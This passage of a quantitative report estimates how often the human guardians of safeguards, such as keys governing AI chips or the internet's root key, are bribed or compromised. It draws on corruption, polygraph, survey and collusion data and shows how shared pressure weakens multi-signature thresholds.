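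The rules generally require enough random tests each year to cover half the workforce. According to the law firm Pillsbury, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission has proposed cutting this to 25% for plant employees without critical safety or security duties, because such groups have lower rates of positive tests and cheating. If each test is an independent draw, the chance that a given person avoids every test is:

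| Random tests per 100 staff each year | Not tested in one year | Not tested in five years |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 61% | 8% |
| 25 | 78% | 29% |

Halving the number of tests more than triples the share of people who go five years without one.

The Pacific Northwest National Laboratory used reports from 2016 to 2019 to develop measures for comparing plants, including one for attempts to cheat on drug tests, which regulators call subversion. These attempts are arguably closer to a compromise than drug use, since an employee who smuggles in someone else's urine is deliberately deceiving a safety check. But plants can count only the attempts that failed. If saliva tests replace some urine tests, as the proposed rule would allow, collectors will be able to watch more closely. This could expose more attempts or deter them, as with the access logs at the IRS.

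Drug use is only a stand-in for compromise. *Analysis of Human Reliability Program Data* (Chirayath, 2024) lists preventing insider threats as one of the two main aims of reliability programmes for nuclear staff, and someone with an expensive addiction may well be easier to bribe or blackmail. But if 0.5% of guardians used drugs and were ten times as likely as their colleagues to be compromised, they would still account for only about 5% of all compromises. A falling rate of positive drug tests therefore shows little about how many inspectors take bribes.

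### Polygraph screening and false positives

Some US agencies try to detect betrayal more directly by questioning staff while a polygraph records heart rate and other bodily responses. The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) described the scientific evidence for this practice as "scanty and scientifically weak". In 52 sets of laboratory data, the median accuracy index was 0.86, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. At 0.86, if researchers picked one liar and one truthful person at random, the liar would have the more suspicious chart 86% of the time.

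To show what this means for screening, the council imagined 10,000 employees, ten of them spies, and a polygraph with a slightly better index of 0.90. If examiners set the threshold low enough to catch 80% of the spies, they get these results:

| | Spies | Other employees | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fail | 8 | 1,598 | 1,606 |
| Pass | 2 | 8,392 | 8,394 |

About 16% of the innocent employees fail, and because they outnumber spies by 999 to one, only one in 200 employees who fail is a spy. An analyst who counted everyone who failed as compromised would overstate the prevalence by a factor of 160. With a stricter threshold, only 39 innocent employees would fail, but eight of the ten spies would pass.

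Could the analyst subtract the expected false positives? In principle, the true share follows from the share of people who fail:

true share = (share who fail − false-positive rate) ÷ (detection rate − false-positive rate)

With the council's figures, this correctly gives 0.1%, or ten spies. But the formula is reliable only if the analyst knows the false-positive rate almost exactly. If 16% of innocent employees fail but the analyst assumes 15%, the formula gives about 160 spies. If the analyst assumes 17%, the answer is negative. Laboratory studies cannot measure the rate that precisely for real employees, who have far more at stake than volunteers in an experiment.

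When an offence is rare, nearly everyone who fails a screening test for it is innocent. The same is true of people flagged by software that looks for unusual behaviour on a network. A failed test is still useful for deciding whom to investigate, provided that investigators expect most leads to clear the person.

### Asking people in confidence

Employees know whether they have stolen from their employer, but few will say so if the answer could cost them their job. Randomised response protects them by adding chance to their answers. Each person flips a coin in private. Those who get heads say yes, whatever the truth. Those who get tails answer honestly. Nobody can tell whether a particular yes is a confession or a coin that landed on heads, but the researcher knows that about half of all respondents had to say yes, so:

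share who say yes = ½ + ½ × true share

true share = 2 × share who say yes − 1

Suppose 530 of 1,000 employees say yes. About 500 of them got heads and had to say yes. The other 30 are about 6% of the roughly 500 who got tails, which matches the formula (2 × 0.53 − 1 = 0.06).

The protection makes the estimate much less precise. The number of heads among 1,000 flips varies by chance, and the formula doubles the resulting error, so the margin around that 6% is about six percentage points either way. The method is impractical for rare offences. To measure a true share of 0.1% to within 0.1 points, a researcher would need about 3.8 million respondents, far more people than any profession of guardians contains. A direct question would need about 3,800 if everyone answered honestly.

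Some people also break the rules. An innocent employee who gets heads may refuse to say yes because it feels like a false confession. If 2% of those with heads say no, the estimate falls by two percentage points, from 6% to 4% in the example. For an offence that only 0.1% have committed, the same refusal rate would make the estimate negative.

A second method, the unmatched count, avoids this awkwardness. Researchers give one group a list of harmless statements, such as "I own a bicycle", and ask only how many are true. A second group gets the same list plus a statement about theft. If the first group averages 2.1 and the second 2.4, about 30% of the second group have stolen something. Wimbush and Dalton (1997), in *Base-Rate for Employee Theft*, used both methods on employees who had access to cash or to goods they could easily sell. They found that the base rate depends on how much an employee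 must take for the theft to count as nontrivial. A rate based on a threshold of a few dollars describes a very different group of people from one based on a few thousand.

*Theft by Employees* (1983), the best-known survey of employee theft, used ordinary anonymous questionnaires. The sociologists Richard Hollinger and John Clark surveyed about 9,000 employees of 47 US retailers, manufacturers and hospitals. About a third admitted taking property from their employer in the previous year. That would be roughly 3,300 per 10,000 a year, nearly a thousand times the recorded corruption rate of US border staff.

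Most of what they admitted was petty. Among the retail workers, about 29% had misused their staff discount, about 7% had taken merchandise and about 3% had taken money. A safeguard designer who used the figure of a third would count guardians as compromised for misconduct as minor as lending a relative their discount card.

### Why grave acts are harder to survey

Surveys reveal less about more serious acts because admitting to them is riskier. If a questionnaire turns out not to be anonymous, an employee who admitted misusing a discount risks little, but one who admitted spying risks prison. The worst offenders may also ignore the survey, or may already have left or been dismissed.

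Mistaken answers are also a problem, as they are in surveys of organisations. If ten of 10,000 employees have sold secrets, half of them admit it, and one in 200 of the others ticks yes by mistake, the survey will show 55 confessions, only five of them real. If the survey asked about theft, and theft were as common as Hollinger and Clark found, the same 50 mistakes would barely change a total of more than 3,000 honest admissions.

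A question about the past year does not give the yearly rate of new cases either, because it also counts people who began earlier and are still active. In the earlier example of 20 new compromises per 10,000 person-years, lasting three years on average, 60 people in 10,000 would already be compromised when the year began, and 20 more would be compromised during it. An analyst who counted all 80 as new cases would overstate the rate fourfold.

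Surveys would be better suited to measuring how often people are approached. An employee who refused a bribe has little reason to hide it, so a plain question might be enough: has anyone outside the organisation offered you money or threatened you in the past year to make you break the rules? If 20 of 1,000 inspectors said yes, the approach rate would be about 2% a year, with a margin of about 0.9 percentage points. Those who accepted an offer would probably deny receiving one, but if only a few in 100 accept, their denials would hardly change the total. If 1% of approaches led to compromise, the survey would imply an underlying rate of 2 per 10,000 person-years, not counting anyone who acted unprompted.

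## What annual rate can be defended for a guardian

Nobody has published a measured compromise rate for guardians. A designer has to borrow a rate from people whom somebody has measured, known as a reference class, and adjust it:

1. Choose a class whose jobs and offences resemble the guardian's.
2. Take its recorded rate.
3. Divide by the detection probability and the reporting probability.
4. Widen the result for differences in role and temptation.
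5. State a range, with the assumptions that produced it.

### From border officers to guardians

US border officers, whose work resembles an inspector's, are probably the closest comparison group with a reliable headcount. The count should exclude theft of government property and idle database searches, because the offence should be comparable as well as the job. Mission-compromising corruption alone came to 2.4 per 10,000 person-years across the whole workforce. The rate among officers and agents would be about 3.4 if they committed all the offences, so 3 per 10,000 person-years is a fair starting point.

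Where researchers had outside information, the detection probability was mostly between 0.2 and 0.5. The border count includes only officers who were arrested or indicted, so the reporting probability here is the chance that an identified officer faces charges instead of resigning quietly. Employers in the latest ACFE survey referred 54% of their cases to the authorities. A law enforcement agency probably refers more, so 0.5 to 0.9 seems reasonable.

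The smallest correction gives 3 ÷ (0.5 × 0.9), or about 7 per 10,000, and the largest gives 3 ÷ (0.2 × 0.5), or 30. The table applies the same corrections to two other classes:

| Reference class and offence | Recorded rate per 10,000 | Corrected rate per 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Border officers, mission-compromising corruption | 3 | 7 to 30 |
| Tax staff, confirmed unauthorised disclosure | 0.6 | 1.3 to 6 |
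| Clearance holders, espionage | 0.005 | 0.01 to 0.05 |

The choice of reference class affects the estimate far more than the correction for underreporting, since the recorded rates differ by a factor of 600 and the corrections by a factor of only 4.5. Even the largest multiplier from the Venona cables, 58, would raise the espionage rate only to 0.3 per 10,000.

The espionage rate is a poor substitute for the border figure because a guardian holds something specific that an attacker needs, while many clearance holders never see a secret. But if nobody is trying to defeat the safeguard, its guardians may receive as few offers as most clearance holders, so the range should extend well below the border figure.

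Suppose, then, that a guardian's rate could be anywhere from a tenth of the border officers' corrected rate to ten times it. This factor of ten is a judgement. Multiplying all the extremes together gives 0.7 to 300 per 10,000, but the true rate would be that extreme only if every assumption were wrong in the same direction. If the errors are independent and each range has a 90% chance of containing the truth, the widths combine on a logarithmic scale like the sides of a right-angled triangle:

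combined width = √[(ln 2.5)² + (ln 1.8)² + (ln 100)²] ≈ 4.7

The three numbers are the ratios of the highest to the lowest value for detection, reporting and role. The top of the combined range is therefore about 113 (e^4.7) times the bottom. The range is centred on 14 per 10,000 person-years and runs from about 1.3 to 150.

If detection and reporting were known exactly, the ratio would fall only from 113 to 100, so better estimates of undetected corruption would hardly help. The designer would learn much more from evidence about how guardians differ from border officers.

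### Better vetting, richer targets

Several differences should make guardians more honest than the border officers of 2005 to 2012. The border agency was hiring fast and had fallen behind on reinvestigations. An employer with 20 guardians can interview each of them every year, pay them well and record every use of a key. It can also move someone with sudden debts or a bitter grievance to other work before anything happens.

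Vetting has limits, though, because employers' checks found nothing on most of the offenders in the ACFE survey who had been checked. Close monitoring may deter a technician from copying a key, but it does less to prevent bribed approvals. Where monitoring shortens compromises without preventing them, it lowers the prevalence but not the yearly rate.

The value of the target, however, is a reason to assume a higher rate. A smuggler bribes an officer to let one load through, while a government that wanted to run thousands of restricted chips might consider even a guardian's lifetime pay a cheap bribe. There are also few guardians, so its intelligence service could study each one.

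Governments have already been accused of using technology staff in this way. The US Department of Justice's *United States v. Ahmad Abouammo* sets out charges that two Twitter employees gave Saudi officials private information about users, including dissidents. Prosecutors also accused one of them of giving the FBI false documents about payments from a Saudi official. A key that unlocks a country's supply of AI chips is a much more valuable target than a social network's user data.

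### Approaches and yielding

Leaving aside people who act unprompted, the yearly rate is the number of approaches per year times the rate per approach. Vetting mainly lowers the rate per approach, while a valuable target attracts more approaches and larger offers. Nobody has measured either quantity for guardians, but a designer can see what each combination implies. The figures below are compromises per 10,000 person-years:

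| How often a guardian is approached | 1% give in | 5% give in | 20% give in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Once a century | 1 | 5 | 20 |
| Once a decade | 10 | 50 | 200 |
| Once a year | 100 | 500 | 2,000 |

The table provides a check on the earlier range. If 5% of real offers or threats succeed, the central figure of 14 per 10,000 a year implies that each guardian receives one about every 36 years, and the top of the range implies one about every three years. The range is therefore too low for a designer who expects a hostile state to approach every guardian every year, and the table is the better basis for an estimate.

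A recruiter can also try the guardians one after another. If each has a 5% chance of accepting, the chance that at least one of 20 accepts is 64%. But each refusal exposes the recruiter to a report. Suppose 5% accept, 50% refuse and report the offer, and the rest refuse and keep quiet. If a single report ends the operation:

chance of success ≈ 5 ÷ (5 + 50) ≈ 9%

If only 10% report, the chance rises to about 32%. Training guardians to respond to offers, as Moldova trained its officials, could therefore protect a safeguard even if the training didn't make them more honest.

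### Twenty guardians over ten years

Yearly rates this small are hard to picture, so it helps to convert them into the chance of at least one compromise over the life of a safeguard. Twenty guardians serving for ten years make 200 person-years. If they act independently and share the same rate, the formula for "at least one" gives a chance of 1 − e^(−rate × 200):

| Yearly rate per guardian | Chance of at least one compromise |
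|---|---|
| 1 per million | 0.02% |
| 1.3 per 10,000 (bottom of the range) | 2.6% |
| 3 per 10,000 (recorded rate for border officers) | 6% |
| 14 per 10,000 (middle of the range) | 24% |
| 1 per 100 | 86% |
| 150 per 10,000 (top of the range) | 95% |

If one guardian in a million is compromised each year, the designer could reasonably spend the security budget elsewhere, but if the rate is one in 100, a safeguard that fails when any one guardian is compromised will probably fail.

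### When nothing has happened yet

An organisation that has never caught a guardian might hope to use its own record instead of a borrowed rate. Its observed rate is zero, but the true rate could still be well above that. If compromises follow a Poisson distribution, the chance of seeing none in n person-years is:

chance of none = e^(−rate × n)

The 95% upper limit is the rate at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance. Setting the formula equal to 0.05 and taking logarithms gives:

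rate = −ln(0.05) ÷ n = 2.996 ÷ n ≈ 3 ÷ n

This is the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* recommends it to surgeons, who might otherwise conclude that an operation is safe because none of their patients has had a particular complication. The rule also works for the chance of failure per trial, as in the New York police tests, but only when there are many trials. For the team of six who all refused a staged bribe, it gives 50% per approach instead of the exact 39%.

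The same method works after a few compromises, but the limit is higher. With one compromise the 3 becomes 4.7, with two it becomes 6.3 and with three 7.8. An organisation that has caught one person in 1,000 person-years has an observed rate of 10 per 10,000, but the true rate could be as high as 47 per 10,000, even if it caught everyone who was compromised.

### The holders of the internet's root key

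The internet's domain name system translates names into numerical addresses. Digital signatures let computers check that the answers are genuine, and all of those signatures ultimately depend on one root key. IANA, which manages the root, lists the outsiders who help generate, back up and use that key in *Trusted Community Representatives*. It bars anyone directly affiliated with the organisations that run the root, including its parent body ICANN, from these posts.

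The 21 posts are for 14 cryptographic officers and seven recovery key share holders, who help protect the backup. *Trusted Community Representative Roles* explains that each officer brings to the signing ceremonies a safe-deposit key that gives access to the credentials for using the root key. ICANN chose the first group before a ceremony on 16 June 2010, according to DNSSEC Deployment's *ICANN names trusted community representatives* (2010). Forty people have since held the 21 posts, and four of the original group still serve.

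Twenty-one representatives over 16 years make 21 × 16 = 336 person-years, ignoring short vacancies and backups waiting for a post. No compromise of a representative is publicly known, so the rule of three gives an upper limit of 3 ÷ 336, or about 0.9% a year.

That limit assumes that any compromise would have become known. If half would go unnoticed, the record counts as only 168 person-years and the limit doubles to 1.8%. If four in five would go unnoticed, the limit is about 4.5%. IANA's list shows the years in which people left but not the reasons, so a quiet removal would look like a retirement.

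Sixteen years without a case are therefore weak evidence of a low rate. If the representatives turned at the rate at which border staff are arrested or indicted for corruption, 3.4 per 10,000 a year, there would be an 89% chance of seeing no cases in 336 person-years. Showing that the rate is below 1 per 10,000 a year would take 30,000 person-years without a case, or more than 1,400 years with 21 posts.

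The representatives may also receive few offers. An officer's safe-deposit key is of little use outside a ceremony, where other people watch the officer use it. Their record is therefore weak evidence about a technician who can approve a device alone.

### Combining a clean record with other evidence

Bayesian updating uses what is known about people in other jobs, which the rule of three leaves out. The analyst starts with a prior, a distribution showing how plausible each rate seems before the new data, then revises it using those data to get a posterior.

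For a yearly rate, the gamma distribution is convenient. It has two parameters, a and b, and its density at a given rate is proportional to:

rate^(a − 1) × e^(−b × rate)

The probability of seeing k compromises in n person-years is proportional to rate^k × e^(−n × rate). Multiplying the two gives another gamma distribution, in which a has become a + k and b has become b + n. Its mean is:

updated mean rate = (a + k) ÷ (b + n)

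The prior works as if the analyst had already seen *a* compromises in *b* person-years. With *a* set to 0.4 and *b* to 100, it roughly matches the range from the border figures. Half of this distribution lies below about 14 per 10,000, and about 5% lies above 166. The mean is 40 per 10,000 because a small chance of a very high rate pulls it up. The distribution's lower tail extends further than that of the earlier range and reaches the rates for clearance holders.

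Adding no compromises in 336 person-years changes the mean to 0.4 ÷ 436, or about 9 per 10,000. With half the compromises unnoticed, n is 168 and the mean is about 15. The answer also depends on the prior:

| Prior | a | b | Mean after 336 clean person-years, per 10,000 | 95% upper limit, per 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every rate equally plausible | 1 | 0 | 30 | 89 |
| Jeffreys prior, another standard choice | 0.5 | 0 | 15 | 57 |
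| Matched to the border figures | 0.4 | 100 | 9 | 38 |
| Same mean as the row above, but more confident | 4 | 1,000 | 30 | 58 |

The first row reproduces the rule of three. The first two priors are both meant to express ignorance, yet one gives twice the mean of the other. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) reports the same sensitivity to the choice of prior in the equivalent calculation for trials, and argues that analysts with no recorded events should use what they know from other sources.

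In one example, a new contrast agent for X-ray images caused no serious reactions in 167 patients. The rule of three gives an upper limit of 1.8% for the risk of a serious reaction, twelve times the known risk of the old agent. A prior centred on the old agent's risk gives a limit of 0.11%. This lower figure is reasonable only if the two agents are alike. Likewise, a rate borrowed from border officers is reasonable for guardians only if the two groups are alike.

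The gamma distribution also makes it easy to average over uncertainty in the rate. The chance of no compromise in m future person-years is [b ÷ (b + m)]^a. For 20 guardians over ten years, the prior matched to the border figures gives a 36% chance of at least one compromise. Using only the prior's median rate gives about 25%, and using only its mean gives 55%. The 36% is the right summary because it averages over all the possible rates, weighted by how plausible each one is.

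Winkler and colleagues warn against using the upper limit everywhere to be safe, because a cautious figure for one rate can make another risk look smaller. Their example is Smith's newborn daughter, who was the first baby to test positive for a rare metabolic disorder in a screening programme that had correctly cleared about 13,000 others. The rule of three gave a high limit for the test's false-positive rate, which implied only a 1.8% chance that she had the disorder. An estimate based on all the available information put the chance at 5.3%.

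Suppose monitoring software flags half of compromised guardians and 1% of honest ones. If one guardian in 10,000 is compromised, only about one flagged guardian in 200 is compromised. If the designer assumes a rate of one in 100 to be safe, the employer will think about one flagged guardian in three is compromised, and may dismiss many honest people.

### Insider cases at AI companies

AI companies might supply a better reference class, because their staff work with the same technology as many future guardians and attract interest from the same rivals and governments. But there are few cases with a court finding, and many more accusations.

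Linwei Ding joined Google as a software engineer in 2019. Prosecutors said he uploaded more than 500 confidential files to a personal account between May 2022 and May 2023, according to Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026). The files covered Google's AI chips and the software that links thousands of chips into supercomputers.

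In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade-secret theft. The US Department of Justice said the trial evidence showed that he intended to benefit two entities controlled by the Chinese government. In August the judge threw out the espionage convictions for lack of evidence that Ding intended or knew he would benefit that government, but upheld the theft convictions, according to The Standard's *Ex Google engineers conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*. His sentence was one year in prison less a day, as Miller (2026) reports in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*. Whether a dataset listed him as a convicted spy or only as a thief would therefore depend on whether it was compiled before or after the August ruling.

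The charge against an OpenAI engineer arrested in October 2026 is still unproven. Staff found a recorder behind a television in an executive conference room about two days after someone installed it (US Department of Justice, *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI*, 2026). The engineer pleaded not guilty to one count of secretly recording private conversations and faces trial on 20 January 2027 (Constantin, *Ex-OpenAI engineer in bugging case faces January trial*, 2026). Prosecutors have not charged him with espionage. A judge later granted him bail, citing insufficient evidence that he was spying for the Saudi government (The Jerusalem Post, *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case*).

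OpenAI said it had no indication that the arrested employee had improperly accessed or taken model weights, source code or customer data, according to ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026). Even if a court convicts him, other breaches may not be discovered as quickly, because someone can find a physical recorder but a copied key may leave no trace.

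A wider search adds accusations that are less relevant to AI safeguards. In February 2026, the US Department of Justice announced the indictment of three engineers (*Silicon Valley Engineers Charged With Stealing Trade Secrets From Leading Tech Companies*). Two had worked at Google, but the Google secrets concerned a phone processor, according to Bloomberg Law's *Ex-Googlers Charged With Stealing Phone Processor Secrets* (2026).

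Other accusations come from employers' disputes over departing staff. xAI sued a former researcher, alleging that he took secrets about its Grok model to bring to OpenAI and admitted it in writing, according to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Researcher Stole Trade Secrets to Take To OpenAI, Suit Says* (2025). Law360's *Apple Says Even More OpenAI Workers Stole Trade Secrets* reports Apple's allegation that at least 11 more former employees kept or used its information when they left for OpenAI. OpenAI accuses a former employee of sending more than 100 confidential files to personal accounts before returning to Apple, which denies the claim, according to Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Claims Ex-Employee Sent 100+ Secret Device Files to Personal Accounts* (2026).

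The numerator is therefore one if it includes only Ding's conviction, two if it also includes the OpenAI charge, and more than a dozen if it includes civil allegations as well. Civil suits also overrepresent engineers hired by rivals, because a company can sue the rival but may have nobody to sue when a guardian takes cash from an unknown buyer. None of these people is accused of selling a safeguard's key or approving a tampered device.

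The denominator is even less certain. Google's parent, Alphabet, has employed roughly 185,000 people in recent years, or about 925,000 person-years from 2022 to 2026. Counting only Ding's case, the rate would be 0.01 per 10,000 person-years. If only 5,000 employees could open the files he took, it would be 0.4, though a single case is consistent with rates from 0.01 to 2.2. Both estimates are biased because Google was selected for having a case, and a fair count would also include AI developers that caught nobody.

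The AI cases show that staff at these companies can betray them, and that some thefts begin years after hiring. But the cases are too few, and depend too much on who sues whom, to replace the border figures.

### Whether to use a number at all

Some security designers would reject estimating an annual rate and assume that any guardian may be compromised. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report on preventing the theft of advanced models, comes close to this approach. It lists bribery and extortion of staff among the ways to steal weights, and grades defences by the attackers they should withstand, from amateurs to the most capable states. Its advice to give fewer people access to the weights does not depend on how many employees are compromised each year.

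The best argument for this approach is that attackers respond to a safeguard's design. A recruiter will look for the guardian with the most access and the least supervision, so a rate measured before the safeguard existed may be badly wrong once the safeguard protects something valuable. People also repeat numbers without their assumptions, so "14 per 10,000" could appear in a safety document as if someone had counted it.

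A designer who assumes that any guardian may be compromised must still decide how many compromised guardians to plan for. If all of them could be compromised at once, no arrangement of people would be safe. A designer who requires two signatures has already judged that two dishonest signers are much less likely than one. Writing down a range for the annual rate of compromise lets others criticise that judgement. Designers face similar choices when budgeting, since money for a second inspector could instead buy better locks or tamper-resistant hardware.

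Often the range is precise enough to decide. Suppose a second inspector costs $150,000 per guardian per year and would prevent 90% of the expected loss from compromise. The extra inspector pays for itself if the yearly rate exceeds:

break-even rate = 150,000 ÷ (0.9 × loss per compromise)

| Loss per compromise | Break-even rate per 10,000 | Compared with the range of 1.3 to 150 |
|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 1.7 | Worth paying for across almost the whole range |
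| $50 million | 33 | Depends on the rate |
| $5 million | 333 | Not worth paying for anywhere in the range |

People who disagree about the rate can still agree on what to do in the top and bottom rows. In the middle row, the decision depends on whether they use the mean or the median. Expected losses depend on the mean, which is 40 per 10,000, so the second inspector is worth the money. An organisation that used the median, 14 per 10,000, would turn the inspector down because that figure is below the break-even rate.

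## From one guardian to a group

A second inspector can prevent 90% of the loss from compromise only if the two are seldom compromised together. The same condition applies to any safeguard that splits a key among several holders or requires several signatures.

Cryptographers can prove that an attacker who controls fewer than a set number of people will fail, but they have to assume that the attacker stays below that number. *Threshold Authorization Without Threshold Signatures* (2026), a design for shared custody of signing keys, assumes that fewer than t members are fully compromised, where t is the custody threshold. It treats a member whose signing key has leaked separately from one whom the attacker controls completely. The proof doesn't establish how likely it is that at least t members are compromised, and designers are tempted to estimate this by multiplying each member's probability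 of compromise.

### Three of five key holders

Suppose any three of five key holders can defeat a safeguard, and each has a 0.01 chance of being compromised. (A rate of 14 per 10,000 a year adds up to about that over seven years.) If the five are independent, the chance that at least three are compromised is:

10 × 0.01³ × 0.99² + 5 × 0.01⁴ × 0.99 + 0.01⁵ ≈ 0.00001

There are ten ways to pick three holders from five. Adding the smaller probabilities that four or five holders are compromised gives a total of about 1 in 100,000.

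Now add a 1-in-1,000 chance that one employer, state or recruiter puts pressure on all five and raises each person's probability to one half. Under that pressure, three or more of them give way half the time:

0.999 × 0.00001 + 0.001 × 0.5 ≈ 0.0005

The total is about 5 in 10,000, roughly fifty times higher, yet each person's probability has risen only from 1% to 1.05%. A designer who measured that 1.05% perfectly and put it into the first formula would still get about 1 in 100,000. The correlation between any two holders is only about 0.02.

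Requiring more signatures helps much less than multiplication suggests:

| Holders needed | Chance if independent | Chance with shared pressure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 1 in 20 | 1 in 20 |
| 2 of 5 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 560 |
| 3 of 5 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 2,000 |
| 4 of 5 | 1 in 20 million | 1 in 5,300 |
| 5 of 5 | 1 in 10 billion | 1 in 32,000 |

Going from three signatures to four cuts the independent figure about 200-fold, but the figure with shared pressure less than threefold.

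These results depend on how much the pressure raises each person's probability. With a probability of 0.2 instead of 0.5, the three-of-five figure would be seven times the independent one, and with 0.1 it would be only twice the independent one. But at 0.5, even a 1-in-50,000 chance of the pressure is enough to double the independent figure.

### Common causes in nuclear plants

Nuclear engineers face the same problem with backup equipment. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's risk models group components that the same cause could disable, usually because they share a manufacturer, a maintenance crew or an environment. *Estimators for the Binomial Failure Rate Common Cause Model* (Atwood, 1980) works out the statistics of a model with the same structure as the key-holder example. In this model, components fail independently at a low rate, but occasionally a shock hits the whole system and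 each component then fails with a fixed probability.

Atwood mentions a report of a reactor in which 96 control rods failed to insert fully. The report suggested that oil may have leaked past 96 independent piston seals. Atwood did not believe such a coincidence and assumed an unrecognised common cause.

Kelly and Hemphill tested several ways of estimating common-cause failures on simulated data and found this model the best of them when such failures are extremely rare. But it can underestimate the risk if real failures don't follow its assumptions, and failures involving people could easily depart from them. For example, a government that seizes an office may obtain every signature rather than half of them. A 1-in-10,000 chance of such a seizure would raise the five-of-five figure from 1 in 32,000 to about 1 in 7,600.

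When inspectors find one faulty component, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission adjusts the probability that a common cause has affected the others in its group. An employer should do the same after catching a compromised guardian, and should not simply replace that person. In the three-of-five example, finding one compromised holder raises the chance that at least two of the other four are also compromised to about 3%, compared with 0.06% if compromises were independent.

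### The root key's one in a million

The designers of the internet's root key ceremonies apparently calculated a group risk. In *My View Of The DNSSEC Root Key Signing Ceremony*, Kolkman (2015) quotes a blog post by Ólafur Guðmundsson, who writes that the division of roles keeps the chance of a successful conspiracy below 1 in 1,000,000, "assuming a 5% dishonesty rate". Guðmundsson adds that this rate is formally in the specification.

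The cryptographic officers alone could not provide that much protection, so the target must rely on other participants too. Public Technical Identifiers' *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025), from the ICANN affiliate that operates the key, requires three of seven officers to activate it. If each officer independently has a 5% chance of being dishonest, the chance that at least three are dishonest is about 1 in 270. If a conspiracy also needed three particular staff members, each with the same 5% chance, its probability would fall to about 1 in 2 million. But a 1-in-1,000 chance of pressure that raised everyone's chance of being dishonest to 50% would increase that to about 1 in 10,000, a hundred times the target.

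The current policy doesn't include a dishonesty rate, but it bars people from the organisations that run the root and also requires the officers to come from different organisations. The same rule applies to the seven recovery key share holders, five of whom are needed to rebuild the key that protects the root key. ICANN's *Review of Trusted Community Representation in Root Zone DNSSEC Key Signing Ceremonies* (2014) described the officers and share holders as volunteers who paid their own costs, so they had no common paymaster at the time. ICANN asked the public whether compensating them would make them less independent.

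Separating the key holders this way can help a great deal. Suppose the five holders are split two, two and one among three employers, and each employer has its own 1-in-1,000 chance of coming under pressure. Pressure on any one employer now reaches at most two holders, so a third has to be compromised for some other reason. The chance of losing the safeguard falls from 1 in 2,000 to about 1 in 40,000. If three holders share an employer, most of that benefit disappears, because pressure on that employer alone can compromise all three. Separate employers also don't protect against a state that can threaten all five holders.

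A threshold also fails if someone can get around it. The root key and the smart cards that activate it are in the same facility, so that ICANN staff can drill open the deposit boxes in an emergency. Kolkman expects ICANN to be open about any such access. The officers check the boxes and tamper-evident bags at each ceremony, so they would detect a break-in only after it happened.

By January 2014, one of the original 21 representatives had resigned, and ICANN had removed none for lack of integrity. That record contains no compromises, so it cannot show whether representatives would be compromised one at a time or several together.

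### How often offenders act together

Evidence on joint offending has to come from proven or investigated cases. In the 2026 edition of its survey, ACFE found that almost half the frauds had more than one perpetrator:

| Perpetrators | Share of cases | Median loss |
|---|---|---|
| One | 51% | $55,000 |
| Two | 18% | $125,000 |
| Three or more | 31% | $324,000 |

Many of these accomplices were outsiders. Other employees made up 48%, vendors 29% and customers 11%. If other employees took part in 48% of the joint cases, about 24% of all cases had two or more insiders. The difference between insiders and outsiders matters for a threshold, because a guardian and an outsider who bribes them count as two perpetrators but only one compromised guardian.

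ACFE suggests that groups cause larger losses partly because people working together can get around controls. Large schemes may also need more people, and investigators may look harder for accomplices when more money is missing.

The survey probably overstates how common collusion is, since each examiner describes only their largest case. Suppose each examiner has ten cases, a quarter of frauds are joint, and the typical joint fraud costs four times as much as the typical solo one. With the spread of losses from the earlier ACFE calculation (a sigma of 2), about 48% of the largest cases would be joint, which is almost exactly the share ACFE reports.

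CERT's court cases show less collusion. The Software Engineering Institute's 2019 slides classify about 1,100 malicious insiders:

| Whom the insider colluded with | Insiders |
|---|---|
| Nobody | 683 |
| Outsiders only | 171 |
| Other insiders only | 61 |
| Both | 67 |
| Unknown | 123 |

Excluding unknowns, 30% of the insiders colluded with someone and 13% with another insider. These are shares of people, whereas ACFE counts cases. If every group of colluding insiders was a pair and the slides count both members, the 128 insiders who worked with a colleague committed 64 schemes, or about 7% of the total.

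Outsiders had recruited or induced 157 of the insiders, or 14%. A recruiter who succeeds with one employee can try another, and the first may help, as Marta Velazquez did when she recruited Ana Montes for Cuba. Controls that require two people to agree can also fail without an outsider recruiting both. *Illicit Cyber Activity in the Banking and Finance Sector* (Randazzo et al., 2004) describes two credit union employees who worked together for several months from 1996 to alter credit reports for money. A rule that two employees must approve every change would not have stopped them if they were the two approvers.

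### Why these shares do not give a correlation

Both datasets rule out multiplying individual rates as a general method, because people who plan a crime together do not act independently. The datasets do not show how large an error this method would produce.

Imagine guardians who work in teams of two. The records show 80 teams with one compromised member and 20 with two, but not how many teams were honest. The possibilities include:

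| Total teams | Chance a given member is compromised | Chance for both, by multiplying | Actual share with both | Error from multiplying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 180 | 1 in 3 | 1 in 9 | 1 in 9 | None |
| 18,000 | 1 in 300 | 1 in 90,000 | 1 in 900 | 100-fold |
| 1,800,000 | 1 in 30,000 | 1 in 900 million | 1 in 90,000 | 10,000-fold |

The same 100 cases are consistent with complete independence and with a 10,000-fold error. The correlation between teammates is zero in the first row and about 0.33 in the other two. An analyst who already knew compromise was rare could therefore estimate the correlation from these records, but only because every team has two members. ACFE and CERT cases come from workplaces of all sizes, and nobody recorded how many colleagues could have joined each scheme.

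Detection may also distort the recorded proportions of solo and joint schemes. A joint scheme has more people who can confess or make a mistake, but its members can also approve each other's work and hide the evidence. Suppose 20 of 100 recorded schemes are joint. If investigators detect 80% of joint schemes and 40% of solo ones, the true joint share is 11%. If they detect only 20% of joint schemes and still 40% of solo ones, the true joint share is 33%. Investigators may also catch only one member of a pair and record the offence as solo.

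### Data that include the honest colleagues

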